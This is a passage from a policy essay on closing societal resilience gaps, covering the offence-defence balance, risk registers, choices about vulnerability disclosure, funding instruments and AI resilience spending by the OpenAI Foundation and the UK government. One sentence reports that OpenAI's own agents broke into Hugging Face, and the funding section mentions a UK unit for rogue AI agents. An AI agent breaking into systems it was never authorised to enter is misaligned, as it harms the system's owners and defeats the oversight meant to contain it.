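### Preferring technologies that favour defence

Planners can also influence which technologies arrive first. Bostrom proposed in 2002 delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. *Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) builds on this idea and distinguishes safety technologies, which make a risky technology less dangerous, from defensive technologies, which protect people against it, and from substitutes, which do the same job with less risk. The first standards for post-quantum encryption, a defensive technology, appeared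 before any quantum computer that could break the older methods.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his version "defensive acceleration". In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he argues for building defences as fast as possible, including cleaner air, secure software and better ways to check information. He cares a great deal about who would control these defences. A respirator protects its owner without giving anyone power over other people, whereas Bostrom's surveillance system would protect everyone but could also make a tyranny permanent. In early 2025 Buterin conceded that defence might not be enough against highly advanced AI, and proposed a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency.

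It is hard to tell which technologies favour defence. An AI tool that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first. Even a perfect missile shield could help an attacker, because a country that had one could launch a nuclear attack without fear of retaliation. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people use "offense-defense balance" to mean several things, such as the cost of each side's efforts, the amount of damage and the temptation to attack. It concludes that asking which side the balance favours is probably less useful than asking what would push it further towards defence.

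### How the balance shifts with investment

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examined what happens when attacker and defender both invest more. In their simple models of land invasions and of attacks on software, extra investment by both sides helps the attacker while overall investment is low, and helps the defender once it is high enough. In a land invasion, for example, a defending army with few soldiers has to leave holes in its front line. Once it can cover the whole line, more soldiers on both sides make the line harder to get through.

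For software, the reason is that both sides search the same program for flaws. Imagine a program with 100 flaws, in which attackers and defenders each find the same share, independently of each other. Attackers can use the flaws they have found that defenders haven't fixed:

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if defenders fix 60 per cent of what they find |
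| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 per cent | 9 | 9 |
| 50 per cent | 25 | 35 |
| 90 per cent | 9 | 41 |
| 99 per cent | 1 | 40 |

In the middle column, better tools make the software more dangerous at first and then much safer. Defenders have to be extremely thorough to get the full benefit, because attackers may need only one flaw. Even when each side finds 99 per cent of the flaws, there is a 63 per cent chance that attackers have at least one flaw they can use. In the last column, the software never becomes safe again, because defenders find the flaws but don't repair enough of them.

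Real organisations are often in the last column. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) criticises applying Garfinkel and Dafoe's result in practice for this reason, since the result assumes that companies will invest in defence. Leading technology companies mostly do, but a small hospital may not. This is a strong reason to rank repair and installation above better tools for finding flaws.

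Later models have added complications. In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), an attacker first responds to a stronger defence by trying harder, and gives up only when the defence becomes too expensive to beat. A defender that stopped halfway might conclude that its spending had failed, when it had spent too little. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models a defender that can start with the advantage and lose some of it by investing more in AI, because an attacker then gains more from undermining that AI.

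*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) compares spending on finding flaws with spending on responding to break-ins. When attacks are very cheap, the defender does best to put all its extra money into response. When they cost twice as much, both kinds of spending are worthwhile. This result suggests moving response up the ranking if AI keeps making attacks cheaper. However, the calculations use chosen numbers, and nobody has yet checked them against data on real attacks and budgets.

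We have even less reason to expect defence to win in biology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of an AI model that is excellent at predicting how proteins behave but still can't easily find a cure for a poison that a weaker model helped design. Vaccines also take much longer to reach people than software fixes. The preference for defence therefore has to be more selective in biology. Respirators and clean air clearly favour defence, but a general tool for designing viruses may not, even if most of its users are making medicines.

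### Whose losses count

The sums above treat every dollar as equal. But a blackout that costs a rich city $100 million may do less harm than one that costs a poor region $10 million. Economists sometimes correct for this by giving each dollar less weight as income rises. If the weight is inversely proportional to income, a dollar lost in a region where people earn $2,000 a year counts 25 times as much as one lost in a city where they earn $50,000. The poor region's loss then counts as $250 million, and the measure that protects it ranks first. Any choice of weights, including equal weights, is a moral judgement.

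National governments make a bigger adjustment, usually without saying so, by leaving out foreigners' losses. Gap B had a worldwide loss of $10,000 billion and a return of 5 to 1. A country that expected 4 per cent of the damage and counted only its own losses would calculate a return of 0.2 to 1 and do nothing. If every country reasons like this, nobody pays for a measure that is worth five times its cost.

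United Nations University's *International Inequality and Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) applies this concern to encryption and proposes global remedies. Countries with older equipment and fewer specialists will probably take longer to migrate. If the hospital in the earlier example needed 15 years to migrate instead of 8, and the machine still arrived on the same day, its last records would be exposed for all 10 years they should stay secret, instead of 6.

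Ranking gaps also requires deciding how much to count losses to future people. Economists usually *discount* later losses, partly because future people may be richer. At 3 per cent a year, a loss of $100 billion in 50 years counts as about $23 billion today, and at 1 per cent, about $61 billion. The choice of rate alone can determine whether a slow programme ranks above a fast one. Discounting makes less sense for a shock that would leave people permanently poorer or leave no one alive, so the ranking should show irreversible losses separately.

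### National risk registers

Many governments already publish a rough ranking of risks. The UK's National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, places each risk on a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of impact. The grid is easy to read and requires departments to rate very different hazards on the same scale.

The scale is too coarse at its extremes to rank civilisational gaps. In the 2023 edition, the top level of impact started at just over 1,000 deaths, so an event that killed 2,000 people would be in the same row as one that killed 20 million. The lowest level of likelihood covered everything below 0.2 per cent, so it included both a 0.15 per cent chance and one a hundred times smaller. Two risks could therefore share a square on the grid even if one had a million times the expected deaths of the other.

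Registers also leave out some slow-moving risks. The 2023 edition described AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-running problem, and kept it off the grid, which was designed for events with a beginning. Slow losses of skill or of public influence are hard to place on the grid for the same reason. Hallett's inquiry found another weakness in the British method, because it planned for a single "reasonable worst case" of each risk. A country that picks influenza as its worst case may prepare for little else.

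The United States has tried to deal with extreme risks separately. A 2022 law required an assessment of global catastrophic risks, and RAND's 2024 report for that assessment covered AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes and rapid climate change. Treating these risks separately avoids the problem of the top row. But like the British register, the report ranks hazards rather than measures to reduce them, and the worst hazard may be one that nobody knows how to reduce.

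### When a published map helps attackers

A complete, ranked list of a country's weak points would be very useful to an enemy. It would also be useful to the people who have to fix them, so keeping it secret has drawbacks too.

For instance, a hundred waterworks may all have the same faulty controller. If nobody publishes the fault, each has a 5 per cent chance that an attacker will try to exploit it in the next year, and only 10 per cent fix it in time. The expected number of successful attacks is 100 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5. Publication raises the chance of an attack to 15 per cent but leads 80 per cent to fix the fault, so the expected number falls to 3. If only half could fix it in time, the expected number would rise to 7.5. Publication is the better choice here only if more than 70 per cent will fix the fault before an attack. That is plausible for a software update, but not for a grid transformer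 that takes a year to replace.

Officials can also publish a warning without the details. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to new encryption, because of unspecified discoveries by AI companies. TRT Haber reported that an AI model had found a theoretical way to break widely used encryption but had not broken it in practice. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said technology companies had seen information they couldn't yet share, and told people not to ignore the warning.

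Withholding the method was surely right if it might work, but it left outsiders with no way to judge how worried to be. The British government and Germany's cyber agency were among those that saw no immediate threat, while CNA reports that bitcoin, which depends on encryption, fell by nearly 14 per cent in a day. An agency can expect people to accept a few warnings like this without evidence, but if nothing visible follows, they will probably take the next one less seriously.

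For most gaps, it works better to publish the target and the total shortfall, such as "40 of our 100 waterworks have less than 72 hours of backup power", and tell only the owners and an independent inspector which 40 they are. The inspector matters because officials can use secrecy to hide neglect as well as weakness. The British government didn't publish the Cygnus report until October 2020. Very little in it would have helped an attacker, but doctors and journalists could have used it to ask why the plans were still insufficient.

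## Who builds, pays for and checks the measures

A gap can stay open for decades even if it is well known, easy to close and high on any sensible ranking. In February 2011, cold weather froze power stations and gas equipment in Texas, and about 3 million customers lost electricity in rolling blackouts. Federal investigators advised owners to protect their equipment against the cold, as the state's regulator had done after a similar freeze in 1989. The advice wasn't binding, and many owners did little about it. A worse freeze in February 2021 cut off more than 4.5 million homes and businesses, some of them for days, and the state counted 246 deaths. Texas made the protection compulsory only after the 2021 freeze.

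### Why known gaps stay open

Power stations in colder states run through harsher winters every year, so the technology was available, but owners in Texas lacked a good enough reason to pay for it. Suppose that winter protection for a power station costs $10 million, brings its owner $4 million in extra expected sales, and saves everyone else $50 million in expected losses. The investment brings society a net gain of $44 million, but the owner loses $6 million. Texas let electricity prices rise steeply in a shortage to reward stations that kept running, but owners can easily ignore a reward that comes once a decade.

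The same problem affects things nobody has built yet. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) explains that some scientific datasets of great public value may never exist because no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to pay for them.

Politicians have a similar problem, because people don't see the disasters that were prevented. In a 2009 study of US elections and disaster spending, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

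Weak points are easier to miss when responsibility is split. In Texas, one agency regulated electricity and another regulated gas, so each could have done its own job fairly well and still missed how the two systems depended on each other. In the 2021 freeze, electricity companies cut power to some gas facilities that nobody had listed as essential. This reduced the supply of gas to power stations, which then produced even less electricity.

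### From a gap to a missing capability

Sometimes the missing measure is research or engineering that nobody is responsible for doing. The US non-profit Convergent Research publishes a Gap Map to find such cases. It lists gaps in research and development, the "foundational capabilities" that would help to close each one, and resources such as existing projects.

Convergent Research's entry *Fragile Supply Chains and Lack of Backup for Critical Infrastructure* names two missing capabilities: a "civilization reboot toolkit" for restarting essential infrastructure after a widespread failure, and better supply chains designed to reuse materials and withstand disruption. The entry lists no existing projects, but some exist. ALLFED works on simple tools and shortwave radio, and Open Source Ecology publishes free designs for basic machines such as tractors and brick presses.

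The entry is a good starting point, but it is too broad to test because it specifies neither a shock nor how quickly services should return. A more useful version of the toolkit might be "six people with no internet or mains electricity can get a town's water pump running within three days". Somebody could build that, try it in ten towns and count the failures. The second capability also contains two aims that can conflict. Reusing its own metal makes a factory less dependent on imports, but optimising away its spare stock leaves it with less to use when deliveries stop.

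A university would struggle to build the water-pump kit, because the work would take several engineers years and produce few papers. A company would struggle too, because towns rarely buy equipment for a disaster they don't expect. A *focused research organisation* is meant for work like this. It is a non-profit start-up with one technical goal, full-time staff and a fixed lifespan. Supporters of the model usually envisage 10 to 30 people, about five years, and a budget of $20 million to $50 million.

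The Lean Focused Research Organization, which Convergent Research helped set up in 2023, has one of the better records. Lean is a free programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, including those used in formal verification. Leonardo de Moura started it at Microsoft in 2013. Many mathematicians came to rely on it, but academics get little career reward for writing documentation or speeding up a program, and free software for mathematicians is hard to sell.

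The new organisation published the first official release of Lean 4 within a few months and has updated it regularly since. Amazon uses Lean to check the design of Cedar, a language for writing rules about who can access what. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote its solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems in Lean and, together with a second system, reached silver-medal standard.

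This is a good record, though the organisation took over a language that was already succeeding, so it can't claim all the credit. Someone will also have to maintain Lean after the original five years. Most resilience tools have this problem, and a fixed-term organisation needs a plan for it from the start. The model doesn't help where the obstacle is a rule, such as the one that stopped American university hospitals from using their own COVID-19 tests.

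### Matching the instrument to the gap

*Regulation* suits gaps like the one in Texas, where owners know what to do but gain too little from doing it. Chile has strict building codes and holds the first seller of a building liable for structural faults for ten years. A magnitude 8.8 earthquake there in 2010 killed about 525 people, a small number for one of the strongest earthquakes ever recorded. But rules don't work without honest checks. England had fire rules for tall buildings, yet a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in 2017. A public inquiry found that companies had manipulated tests on materials used on the outside of the tower and misled their customers.

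*Procurement* can create a buyer where there isn't one. In 2020 the US government ordered hundreds of millions of doses of COVID-19 vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked, so companies could expand production during the trials. An earlier contract for ventilators failed. In 2010 the government hired a small company, Newport, to design a cheap portable model for the national stockpile. A larger medical device manufacturer bought Newport in 2012 and asked to leave the contract two years later, and the government never received any of the ventilators. A second supplier, or a penalty for leaving, might have saved the project. Contracts can also keep good suppliers out. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the British technology trade body techUK, welcomes £80 million for buying research from British companies but calls the design of government contracts a persistent barrier.

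*Liability and insurance* work best for fairly common accidents that the responsible company can afford to pay for. The Hartford Steam Boiler company began insuring American boilers in 1866 and sent inspectors to check them, since every explosion it prevented saved it money. This approach fails when everyone claims at once. In the earlier example, a hundred waterworks each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year. If each failure costs $10 million and the failures are independent, an insurer can expect about one claim a year and could charge each works $120,000, collecting $12 million. If all hundred share the same software flaw, the insurer usually pays nothing, but one year in a hundred it owes $1 billion. Cyber insurers have responded by excluding this kind of risk. Since 2023, the Lloyd's insurance market has required its cyber policies to exclude the worst state-backed attacks,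 which matter most here.

*Stockpiles* suit goods that people will need suddenly and that factories can't supply in time. Finland kept its Cold War reserves when many neighbours ran theirs down, so it had masks to send to hospitals in March 2020. The United States once held some 20 million doses of a smallpox vaccine that also protects against mpox, but nearly all had expired by the time mpox spread there in 2022.

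A *public agency* makes sense when the work never ends and everyone benefits. After a flood killed 1,836 people in 1953, the Dutch government built huge sea defences, and it has since written safety standards, regular inspections and a dedicated fund into law. But a public agency needs an outside check as much as a company does. In New Orleans, the US Army Corps of Engineers designed the floodwalls and local boards maintained them. During Hurricane Katrina in 2005, several walls gave way before the water reached the top, and the Corps later accepted that its designs were partly to blame.

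*Prizes* suit problems where success is easy to recognise and nobody knows who will achieve it. DARPA, a US defence research agency, ran a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. In the 2025 final, the teams' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The finalists agreed to release their systems publicly. The Google Lunar X Prize offered $20 million to the first private team to land a rover on the Moon, but it expired in 2018 without a winner. Many teams could not raise enough money for a mission, and a prize pays out only after the work is finished.

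Most gaps need more than one of these. A prize might produce a better tool for repairing software, but hospitals will still need money to install it and perhaps a rule that requires them to.

### Where the money is going

The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, is potentially the largest private funder of this work. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the Foundation's tax filing valued its stake in OpenAI at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. The Foundation has pledged $25 billion, which covers health as well as AI resilience.

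Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the Foundation's resilience programme. In June 2026, he announced four areas of work in *Resilience in the age of AI*. The first is preventing engineered pandemics, mostly with defences that work against any pathogen. The second is cybersecurity for organisations that can't afford it. The third is the safety of AI models themselves, including independent institutions to evaluate them. The fourth is research on how AI affects young people. The Foundation was then finalising more than $130 million in grants.

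Britain probably has the largest public programme. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) was published on 24 October, days after the PHP shutdowns. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports a further £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to AI agents that go rogue.

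| Funder | Amount | Stated purpose | Form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million | The four areas of its resilience programme | Grants |
| OpenAI | $1 billion | Cybersecurity for essential services, starting in the US | Subsidised tools, training and support |
| UK government | £120 million | AI Security Institute | Public money |
| UK government | £165 million | AI biosecurity, including £100 million for the new lab | Public money |
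| OpenAI and Anthropic | Up to £200 million | The same lab | Mostly model credits and access |
| UK government | £130 million | Finding weaknesses in infrastructure, and AI tools for cyber defence | Public money |
| UK government | £40 million | Unit for rogue AI agents | Public money |

These amounts shouldn't be added together, because some are credits rather than cash. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which reproduces a government text, the lab will start with early detection of biological threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments. Up to two-thirds of its £300 million will come from two AI companies, mostly as credits for their own models. A credit costs the company less than its face value, and the lab can't use it to pay a nurse, buy a freezer or rent a competitor's model. Access to the best models may still be very valuable. OpenAI argues in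 *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that people who defend against biological threats need tools as powerful as those threats.

Credits also expire. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Unveils $25 Million AWS Credit Initiative* describes credits of $50,000 each for organisations that provide essential services, enough for 500 of them. These last until 31 March 2027, so a water company that used them to find flaws this winter would have to pay for its own search next winter.

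Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, describes the British approach as forming new institutions outside existing departments. This should help them hire scientists and work quickly, but it could also split responsibility again. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, the new agentic unit, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre would all have some reason to get involved. Ministers should decide in advance which body would be in charge.

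### What has been awarded so far

The Foundation's giving is growing from a very low base. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the Foundation paid out about $7.6 million in 2024. In 2025 it gave about $41 million, of which $40.5 million went to 208 community organisations, so almost none of it was for resilience. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report from December, says that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million.

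That total isn't broken down by programme, so it is unclear how much went to resilience. In early October, the OpenAI Foundation's home page still listed Zaremba's June essay as the latest news on resilience. The Foundation had been more open about its other programmes. It had described several projects in its $125 million of health-data grants, and OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) introduced the 163 non-profits that would share $50 million for community work. Without a similar list for resilience, outsiders can't tell which gaps the $130 million is meant to narrow, or whether several funders are paying for the same thing. Spending is also slow compared with the pledge. At $1 billion a year, $25 billion would take 25 years to spend, and the $1 billion covers more causes than the pledge does.

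The British sums are plans, so it is too early to expect results. James Mackay of the training company MetaCompliance points out in *Budget comments* that nobody yet knows when the new cyber defence tools will be in use or how far they will act without human oversight. Some older British programmes are further along. The UK government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres* describes a £1 billion investment announced in 2025, and its *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026) invite proposals on detecting pathogens, using AI for tests and treatments, and protective systems other than drugs.

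### Whether developers are passing on the burden

Critics object that AI companies sell products that create a danger, then receive praise for helping others cope with it. OpenAI announced its $1 billion for cyber defenders less than two months after its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, as The Standard's *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefense effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) notes. OpenAI is subsidising its own tools, so a hospital that comes to depend on them may end up paying the company for protection against the kind of threat its models have made worse.

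OpenAI replies that safeguards inside models can't be enough. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million in a ‘world first’* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "no company can sufficiently mitigate these on their own". Zaremba says the early OpenAI team thought making AI benefit society depended mainly on alignment, and now sees alignment as only one part of the problem. They are right that safeguards aren't enough, because a perfectly safe model from OpenAI wouldn't stop a criminal from using someone else's open-weight model with its safeguards removed. But this doesn't settle who should pay for protections outside the models.

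Suppose a developer's model causes $100 million a year in expected damage to other people. Safeguards costing $20 million would prevent $60 million of it, and outside defences costing $15 million would prevent another $20 million. Society should want both, since each prevents more damage than it costs. But a developer that never has to pay for the damage has no financial reason to fund either. If it gives $5 million to a hospital charity and skips the safeguards, the charity benefits, but society is much worse off than it could have been. If the developer had to pay for all the damage, it would fund both measures voluntarily.

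It therefore matters whether resilience money adds to safeguards or replaces them. The evidence on OpenAI is mixed. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company supported requiring shutdown controls and yearly independent audits in California. In November, the state's attorney general sued it over its testing practices, and the company called the suit unfair. Neither a letter of support nor an unproven lawsuit is good evidence of how much risk the company's safeguards remove. Regular audits with public results would be better evidence. Rishi Sunak, who founded the AI Security Institute as prime minister, says in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

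It also matters who chooses the projects. In February, OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the AI Security Institute. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that the company has no influence over which projects the fund selects. This seems a good model. The Foundation's own grants raise more concern because its wealth is mostly OpenAI shares. A researcher it funds who persuaded governments to restrict the company's products might shrink the budget for such research. But the Foundation also controls the company, and could probably do more good by insisting on careful releases than with any grant.

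Zaremba compares AI with electricity, which became safe partly because of independent testers such as Underwriters Laboratories. Fire insurers, which he doesn't mention, paid for the laboratory's early work and had a strong reason to want honest tests, since they had to pay for fire damage. A levy on AI companies, spent by a body they don't control, might come closest to that arrangement. The United States already has a similar tax of a few cents on each barrel of oil, which funds the cleanup of spills when the company responsible can't or won't pay.

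### Resilience as a competitive advantage

If resilience made companies and countries more competitive, they would have a selfish reason to pay for it. Jackson (2026) makes this case in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, published by RAND. He expects damaging accidents to become a normal part of life with AI, because people are adding unpredictable software to systems that are already complicated and tightly connected. He therefore thinks countries should compete on *net* benefit, meaning AI's benefits minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption.

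Jackson compares developing advanced AI to a sprint, and using it to a marathon that begins when the sprint ends. A country that develops the technology second can still come out ahead if it loses less to accidents. In his illustration, the runner-up starts later and gets the same benefits as the leader, but eventually overtakes it because its losses from accidents are 5 per cent lower. He finds that the American and Chinese AI strategies mention managing risk but hardly treat it as a source of national advantage.

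The argument depends heavily on how large those costs are. Suppose the benefit is worth 100 a year to each country, and the leader has a two-year start. If the leader's costs are c, its total after t years is (100 − c)t, and the runner-up's is (100 − 0.95c)(t − 2). The runner-up draws level when the two are equal:

| Leader's costs per year | Leader's net benefit per year | Runner-up's net benefit per year | Years until the runner-up draws level |
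| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90 | 90.5 | 362 |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 42 |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | 6.4 |
| 104 | −4 | 1.2 | Ahead from the start |

Jackson's graphs cover the last two cases, where costs are slightly below or slightly above benefits. He also says that accidents so far have had fairly low costs and have mostly hurt the people who caused them, which is closer to the first row. There, a 5 per cent advantage is nearly worthless. A bigger advantage would help much more. In the second row, a runner-up that halved its costs would catch up with the leader after 6 years. In the last row, a country that never adopted AI would also beat the leader, because its total would be zero.

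That assumes the leader's accidents don't hurt anyone else. Jackson expects them to in his worse scenarios, but the runner-up in his illustration loses nothing while it waits. In the third row, if a fifth of the leader's costs also fell on the runner-up during those two years, the runner-up would lose 36 before it started and draw level after about 14 years instead of 6.4.

The 5 per cent saving in the third row is worth 4.5 a year, but resilience measures also cost money. If the saving costs 3 a year to achieve, the runner-up needs about 15 years to catch up, and if it costs more than 4.5, the runner-up never does. The leader could also copy the runner-up's methods, or use its early access to AI to increase its benefits. Jackson acknowledges that his figures are illustrative and that he holds costs constant for simplicity.

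His argument is still useful, especially as insurance against accidents becoming expensive. But it applies mainly to losses that a company or country would suffer itself. A bank has a competitive reason to keep its own systems running, but much less reason to fund PHP's maintainers, whose work helps its rivals just as much, or to prevent accidents that hurt only other people. Most of the gaps that have stayed open longest are ones where fixing them would largely benefit others, so competition won't remove the need for public money and rules.

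### Judging when a gap is closed

Funders tend to report what they have bought. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* (2026), for example, lists a new vaccine factory, a "Biothreats Radar" with real-time data on biological incidents, and new methods of monitoring wastewater. These are real achievements, and publishing them every year is good practice, but they don't prove that officials would now notice an outbreak sooner.

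The best way to check that a gap has closed is to repeat the test that revealed it, keeping the original target so that officials can't close the gap by lowering the target. The city that could shelter only 1,500 of 5,000 people should cut the power to its halls one winter evening, without warning the staff, and see whether it can open heated places for 5,000 within 24 hours. If the hazard has grown since the first test, the city should also report its result against a higher target.

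The measure also needs money for upkeep. If a tenth of the city's working generators break down each year and nobody repairs them, only 35 per cent will still work after ten years (0.9¹⁰). The expired smallpox vaccines are a real example of this problem. A gap should count as closed only if somebody has a budget to maintain the measure and a date for the next test. If a measure relies on free credits, somebody should know who will pay when they run out.

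Finally, the risk may have moved. Suppose criminals make 20 attempts a month to break into a region's medical computers. Half are against hospitals, where 50 per cent succeed, and half are against small clinics, where 80 per cent succeed, making 13 break-ins a month. The hospitals then improve their defences until only 10 per cent of attempts would succeed, so the criminals make all 20 attempts against clinics, and 16 succeed. The hospitals have closed their gap, but the region has more break-ins than before, though each may do less damage.

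A measure can also move risk into something everyone shares. If every hospital in the country repaired its software with the same AI tool, a flaw in the tool could affect them all at once. Similarly, the AI Biosecurity Lab should check that it could keep working if OpenAI or Anthropic withdrew its models during an outbreak. A single hospital can't see most of these effects, so whoever is responsible for the whole region has to compare total losses before and after a measure is introduced.
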